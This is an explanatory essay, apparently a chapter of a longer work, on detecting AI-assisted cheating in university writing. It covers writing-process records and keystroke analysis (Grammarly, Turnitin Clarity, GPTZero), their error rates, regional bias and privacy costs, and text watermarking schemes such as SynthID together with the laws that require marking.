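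Supervision burdens many students at every exam, while a false accusation affects only a few but can harm each of them far more. No source seems to measure both on a common scale. A university can reduce the burden of supervision by spreading a piece of writing over several short sessions, letting students use their own assistive software on a checked computer, and supervising only the assessments that matter most to the degree. Coursework can then carry fewer marks, so students have less to gain by cheating and the university has less reason to investigate.

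The main obstacle is money. In a comment on Aformeziem's article, Charles Knight calls the take-home essay the "massproduced hamburger of assessment" and says that universities are trying to avoid the cost of replacing it. Aformeziem agrees that every credible alternative takes more staff time per student. For example, giving each of 200 students a 20-minute viva with two examiners would take 133 hours of staff time. Five-minute talks with one tutor would take only about 17 hours, and tutors could hold them in the week the essay is due, while the students still remember writing it.

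## Can records of the writing process or watermarks replace judgements of style?

A teacher who had watched a student write an essay wouldn't need to judge its style, or question the student about it months later. A process record, such as a set of drafts or a log of keystrokes, shows part of the writing process and takes much less effort than watching. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the company running a chatbot builds into its output. A checker with the right software can look for that pattern in a submitted text, even if the student kept no records.

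### What a process record contains

A saved draft shows the text at one moment. A student with a 400-word draft from Tuesday and a 1,500-word essay from Friday can show that they worked on the topic, but not where the other 1,100 words came from. A version history records many of the changes between drafts. Google Docs keeps one automatically, so even a student who never expected an accusation may be able to show a paragraph growing over several evenings. A keystroke log is more detailed, recording each key press and its time. It shows how long the writer paused, what they deleted, where they went back to insert a word and what they pasted.

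Thibault and Sorokin (2024), in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments*, point out that software has to record keystrokes during the writing, because they can't be extracted from a finished document. (Thibault works for Cursive Technology, whose tools the article introduces.) A student accused of cheating on a finished essay therefore can't produce a keystroke log unless software recorded it at the time.

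### Three products and what they record

Grammarly, Turnitin and GPTZero sell or give away software that turns data about the writing process into a report. Most of what follows comes from the companies' own documentation, which describes what each product records but gives no error rates.

With Grammarly's *Authorship*, a student turns on tracking in Google Docs, Microsoft Word or Grammarly's own editor. The software then sorts the text by source, and at launch Grammarly listed categories for typed text, AI-generated text, text modified with AI, text pasted from a known or unknown source, and corrections by Grammarly or another spell checker. The report colours each sentence by category and can replay the whole writing process. The student decides whether to share it. The feature is available on free accounts, and Grammarly counted more than 3 million reports in the first six months of testing.

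The categories haven't always been reliable. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that the initial release showed text a student had put through Grammarly's own "Humanizer" in green under the heading "Typed by a Human". A smaller line said that Grammarly's AI had rephrased it. Grammarly has since changed the presentation, but a teacher who glanced at an older report could easily have mistaken rewritten text for the student's own. Grammarly also has a commercial interest on both sides, because its page advertising Authorship also advertises a tool for rewriting passages that an AI detector might flag.

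Turnitin launched Clarity in March 2025 as a paid add-on (THE Journal, *New Turnitin Product Offers AI-Powered Writing Tools with Instructor Guardrails*, 2025). Students write in Turnitin's online editor, with an AI assistant if the teacher allows one. According to Turnitin's *Introduction to the Clarity Assignment*, Clarity produces a Writing Report only after the student has submitted the work and the due date has arrived. The teacher can then replay the writing process and read the student's conversation with the assistant. Students can see their own report only if the teacher enables this.

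Turnitin says Clarity also automatically flags an essay for potential problems if the student wrote it unusually fast for its length, spent much less time on it than classmates did, or made few changes. It also flags an essay if pasted words make up more than 50% of the final word count, or more than 40% of all the words added during writing.

The last of these rules could easily flag an honest student's essay. Suppose a student pastes in 800 words of their own notes, types 1,000 new words and deletes 600 words of the notes. Only 200 of the final essay's 1,200 words, or 17%, came from the paste. But pasted notes made up 800 of the 1,800 words the student added, or 44%, so Clarity would flag the essay. A teacher who opened the report could see what had happened. Turnitin tells teachers that the report doesn't replace their professional judgement. This is good advice, but teachers need time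 to follow it.

GPTZero's Writing Report can show edits, writing sessions and pastes on a timeline. Adele Barlow, in *Falsely Accused of AI Cheating?*, a guide on the company's website, explains that its Chrome extension builds the replay from the revision history in Google Docs, so a student who wrote the essay there should be able to produce one after an accusation. The report also scores how natural the typing looks. That score needs more caution than anything else in the three products, because it replaces a judgement of whether the prose seems human with a judgement of whether the typing does, and Barlow doesn't say how often it is wrong.

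### Telling composing from copying

If a student retypes a chatbot's essay, the record of the writing process contains no large paste. But people who copy tend to type differently from people who compose. In one experiment, researchers collected 4,992 argumentative essays that online workers in the United States had written before ChatGPT existed, with 30 minutes allowed for each. The researchers chose 500 of the better essays and hired other workers to retype them word for word.

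| Average per essay | Composing | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause | 1.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |

A model trained on 65 measures of this kind sorted 297 of 300 test essays correctly (99%). The published results are inconsistent about whether one or two of the three errors were honest essays. Half of the test essays were honest, so the false positive rate was around 1%, but with so few essays the true rate could plausibly be 4% or 5%. According to the researchers, the honest writers whom the model misjudged had inserted almost nothing, and one had deleted nothing. These writers may have planned each sentence before typing it.

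The test was also easier than real life. The copiers were told to reproduce the text exactly, so none stopped to reword a sentence. The honest writers composed everything at the keyboard in one sitting, without notes. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) compared people writing with and without generative AI, and its detector was right only 75% to 86% of the time. Keystroke records can also be faked, so a normal-looking one doesn't prove that the student composed the text.

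The most realistic figures come from *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025), which studied answers to a five-minute writing task in the Duolingo English Test, a language exam that people take at home under remote supervision. The researchers, who all work for Duolingo, used about 12,000 answers that test takers had copied from an outside source and 126,000 from sessions in which supervisors found no violation. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, their best model caught 41% of the copied answers. Supervisors had already confirmed the copying from video and an AI detector, so the model might do worse on people who hid their copying better.

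Niu and colleagues also compared the model's results for honest test takers across regions. They concluded that the differences were small because the model correctly cleared between 97.2% and 99.8% of these people in every large region. But the same figures mean it wrongly flagged people in Eastern Asia about 12 times as often as people in Northern America. The last column below applies Bayes' rule, assuming that 10% of answers in each region were copied and that the model caught 41% of them.

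| Region | Honest answers wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged answer was copied |
|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 0.2% | 95% |
| South-eastern Asia | 0.3% | 94% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.3% | 93% |
| Southern Asia | 1.5% | 76% |
| Eastern Asia | 2.8% | 62% |

Writing in a second language can't be the whole explanation, because most people in Latin America and South-eastern Asia do that too, and the detector rarely flagged them. Perhaps more candidates in Eastern Asia type model answers from memory, which would look much like copying. Some of the supposedly honest answers may also have been copied, although the researchers filtered the data to reduce this. Whatever the cause, a detector that ignores vocabulary and grammar can still treat groups unequally.

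Jiang and colleagues at ETS, who had earlier looked for language bias in text detectors, tested the fairness of keystroke models on a large writing exam. Their models flagged men's honest answers more often than women's, but the difference was negligible. Rebalancing the training data didn't reliably reduce the bias. This is reassuring about sex bias, at least on that exam, but the regional gap in Duolingo's data remains.

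In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026), also from ETS, considers process data a promising addition to text-based detection, especially in supervised or computer-based exams. Coursework is much less uniform, so findings from exams may not apply to it.

### Is there a normal way to write?

*Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, by Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues, gives a good reason to doubt that comparing a student's typing with their own earlier typing is fairer than comparing it with other people's. The researchers recorded the typing of 423 pupils at two American middle schools for a year as the pupils wrote stories, arguments, lab reports and class notes in Google Docs. They collected 8,576 usable sessions.

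For each typing feature, the researchers calculated the share of the variation that came from lasting differences between pupils. A share of 1 would mean that each pupil always behaved the same way, and 0 would mean that knowing the pupil didn't help to predict the feature. For most of the 41 features, the share was 0 or close to it. The main exceptions were measures of how fast pupils typed within a word or started a new one. Their shares reached 0.5 to 0.7 in some year groups, probably because these speeds depend more on the pupil's hands than on the task.

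So a pupil who revises one essay heavily and hardly revises the next is behaving like most other pupils. Revision and total writing time, which a teacher is most likely to notice in a replay, were among the least stable features. The pupils were about 12 to 14 and wrote in class, and university students may have more settled habits. But an investigator who says "you don't normally write this way" needs records of similar tasks before the comparison means much, whether it is based on keystrokes or style.

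### Writers whose records look suspicious

Records of the writing process can misrepresent students who dictate. Process Feedback's *How to Identify AI-Assisted Writing Patterns*, a guide for teachers from the makers of another replay tool, warns that voice typing can look like pasting because the text arrives in chunks. The tool automatically recognises voice typing in Google Docs, but that won't help students who dictate into a separate program that copes better with their speech and then paste the text across. Clarity could show almost all of an essay written this way as pasted.

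A student who drafts by hand and then types up the result is copying, and a good keystroke model should detect that. But the keystrokes don't show that the student wrote the original. A student who composes in Chinese and then translates the draft themselves may also type the English version quickly and in order, with few deletions. If the same student translates while typing, the record may instead show long pauses in the middle of sentences.

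Disability and assistive software can affect a record in other ways. Word prediction inserts several letters after one key press. A student with a motor disability may type slowly enough to distort every measure of pausing, and one with chronic fatigue may work in many short sessions. Someone who needs a screen reader or a particular font may write in a program that supports it and paste the text into the required editor at the end. Niu and colleagues give no separate results for disabled test takers, so we can't tell from their error rates how often these differences lead to false flags.

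Teachers can also misread ordinary writing habits. Process Feedback says that a smooth, unbroken line of typing may come from retyping another source or from focused free writing, and recommends treating such patterns as "conversation starters, not conclusions". A cluster of tiny edits across the document may just mean the student accepted a spell checker's suggestions.

Universities make these problems worse when they insist on one program. The University of Hong Kong's *Student Writing Assignments in Turnitin Clarity* says that Clarity tracks changes only when students work online in its editor. Griffith University's *What is Turnitin Clarity?* asks students to draft, edit and revise there wherever possible, and warns that a course convenor may review anything they paste. A fairer rule would let students agree on another kind of record before they start, such as photographs of handwritten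 pages, the original audio, or a draft in their first language.

### Protection for the accused, and its price

A good record of the writing process can settle a case that style cannot. Drost's writing history helped to get the charge withdrawn, and drafts and metadata helped to clear the winner of the Caine Prize. But if students without a record look guilty, keeping one becomes a requirement rather than a protection, regardless of who has the burden of proof under the rules.

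The value of a writing record as evidence depends on the student, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of students cheat, and that 80% of honest students can produce a convincing record, compared with 20% of cheats. A convincing record lowers the chance that a student cheated from 10% to about 3%, and having none raises it to 31%. But suppose that among students who dictate or draft on paper, only 30% of the honest ones can produce such a record, with the other figures unchanged. For them, having none raises the chance from 10% to only 11%. A panel that applied the 31% figure to these students would treat a missing record as strong evidence of cheating when it is almost no evidence at all.

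Grammarly presents Authorship as something students can choose to use and share. But it also suggests that teachers ask students to include a report with their assignments, and a student who refuses such a request will stand out.

Students also give up much of their privacy. A replay can show a teacher every clumsy first attempt, including sentences the student deleted because they were too personal or too angry. Timestamps can reveal insomnia, a night job or a last-minute panic. Grammarly says that Authorship collects only the text a student copies from a website and pastes into a Google Doc. But on the same web page it promises a replay of the writing up to "the last keystroke", and it's hard to see how the software could produce one without recording what the student typed.

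Typing rhythm can also identify people. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) used 3,110 pairs of essays by people who had taken a test twice, and found that keystroke patterns could serve as an additional biometric check. Niu and colleagues built a system to find paid helpers who sit exams for several candidates. It combined typing with mouse movements, and recognised 89% of pairs of sessions by the same person while wrongly linking 1% of pairs by different people. This is useful against organised cheating, but it also means that a keystroke log may not be anonymous even with the student's name removed.

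Keystroke data are also easy to gather. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025) presents this as an advantage over tracking people's eyes or measuring their brain activity, since it takes only a keyboard and a short script on a web page. The paper also argues that typing patterns are hard to imitate, which would make it harder to hire someone to write an essay.

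Monitoring can benefit honest students by deterring their classmates from cheating. On one introductory programming course, students plagiarised less when they had to hand in keystroke logs with their code. The effect might be different for essays, and it is unclear from this course how much a less intrusive record would have reduced plagiarism. The least burdensome arrangement is probably for students to keep their version history and show it only if a dispute arises. A teacher who collects every student's keystrokes deters more cheating, but has to monitor the whole class when only a few students cheat.

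### How a text watermark works

A watermark requires no record of the student at all. In the best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the chatbot's software does the following each time it chooses a token:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the whole vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens.
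3. It slightly raises the probability of the favoured tokens, then chooses as usual.

The division changes with every new previous token, so readers don't see the same words coming up again and again. A checker with the key can reconstruct each division and count how many of the tokens in a text were favoured. Ordinary writing should contain about the share expected by chance. If T is the number of tokens checked, γ the share of the vocabulary that is favoured each time, and g the number of favoured tokens found:

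z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. Suppose T is 200, γ is 0.5 and g is 130. Chance alone would give about 100 favoured tokens, so the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so z is about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

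This error rate depends much less on the writer's style than an ordinary detector's does. Even if someone uses a very predictable phrase such as "it is important to note" in every essay, the key determines whether its tokens are favoured, and the writer doesn't know the key. Prose that is dictated, plainly worded or grammatically perfect should contain about the same share of favoured tokens as anyone else's.

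The protection is incomplete because the formula treats each token as a separate coin toss. If a nursing student repeats "the patient's blood pressure" 20 times and the tokens happen to be favoured, the checker counts the same coincidence 20 times. Counting each repeated pair of tokens only once largely fixes this. Even at one error in 90,000, a system that checked a million honest essays would wrongly flag about 11.

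### What editing does to the mark

Editing weakens the watermark because a person's replacement words are favoured only as often as chance predicts. Scattered changes weaken it more than a rewritten passage of the same length, since changing one token also changes which tokens are favoured next. In the examples below, half the vocabulary is favoured for each token, and 65% of the tokens in the chatbot's original text were favoured.

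| Text | Tokens | Favoured | z | How often an unmarked text would score this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, unedited | 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 1 in 35 |
| Longer answer, unedited | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Same answer, second half rewritten | 200 | 115 | 2.1 | 1 in 59 |
| Same answer, half the tokens changed at random | 200 | about 108 | 1.1 | 1 in 8 |
| Essay, unedited | 800 | 520 | 8.5 | Less than 1 in a billion |

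A watermark can therefore survive a fair amount of editing in a long essay, but not in a single paragraph. Hao calls the signal "highly fragile" and notes that running the text through another model can erase it. This is fair for short or heavily rewritten texts, but too pessimistic for a long essay that the student has barely edited.

Hao also points out that watermarking works only if the companies that make language models cooperate. A student can use a model that adds no mark, and people who run a downloadable model on their own computer may be able to switch the mark off. So although a watermark can show that a text came from a particular system, its absence doesn't show that a person wrote it.

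### SynthID, and why OpenAI held back

Google uses a text watermark called SynthID in its Gemini chatbot. SynthID replaces the favoured list with a knockout tournament, in which the model proposes several possible next tokens and a secret scoring rule picks the winner. A checker then measures whether the scores across a text are higher than expected by chance. Google DeepMind described the method in *Nature* in October 2024, along with a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally, so the watermark didn't seem to make the answers worse.

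Google acknowledges that the watermark is weaker when the model has little choice about its next word, as in a factual answer, and that thorough rewriting or translation greatly reduces the checker's confidence. The first limitation might help students who ask a chatbot only to correct their commas, because the model has to reproduce most of their own words, which leaves little room for a watermark. There is much more room if they ask it to make the essay sound more fluent.

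OpenAI had also developed a text watermark, but in August 2024 it said it was hesitant to release it. The company wrote that the method worked well against local changes such as paraphrasing, but less well against translation or rewriting with another model. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing tool.

Liang and colleagues found that detectors in 2023 mistook essays that English learners had written themselves for AI output. Watermarks would avoid this mistake, because those essays wouldn't carry one. But a teacher could do harm by treating a watermark as proof of cheating. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had a chatbot translate it, the translation might carry a strong watermark, even if the course allowed translation.

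OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. The Wall Street Journal reported that in a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. The concern about second-language writers may still be valid, but the survey suggests that not all companies will watermark their text voluntarily.

### Laws that require marking

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular method, such as counting favoured words.

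China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text. They require visible labels in some situations and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden labels are little use to a teacher because they disappear when somebody copies the words into a new document. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text.

These duties fall on companies, and none makes it an offence for a student to submit marked text. The European law also exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. A grammar checker may therefore not have to leave a mark, which would address part of OpenAI's concern. Translation and heavy rewriting fit that exception less easily, and second-language students are among those most likely to need them.
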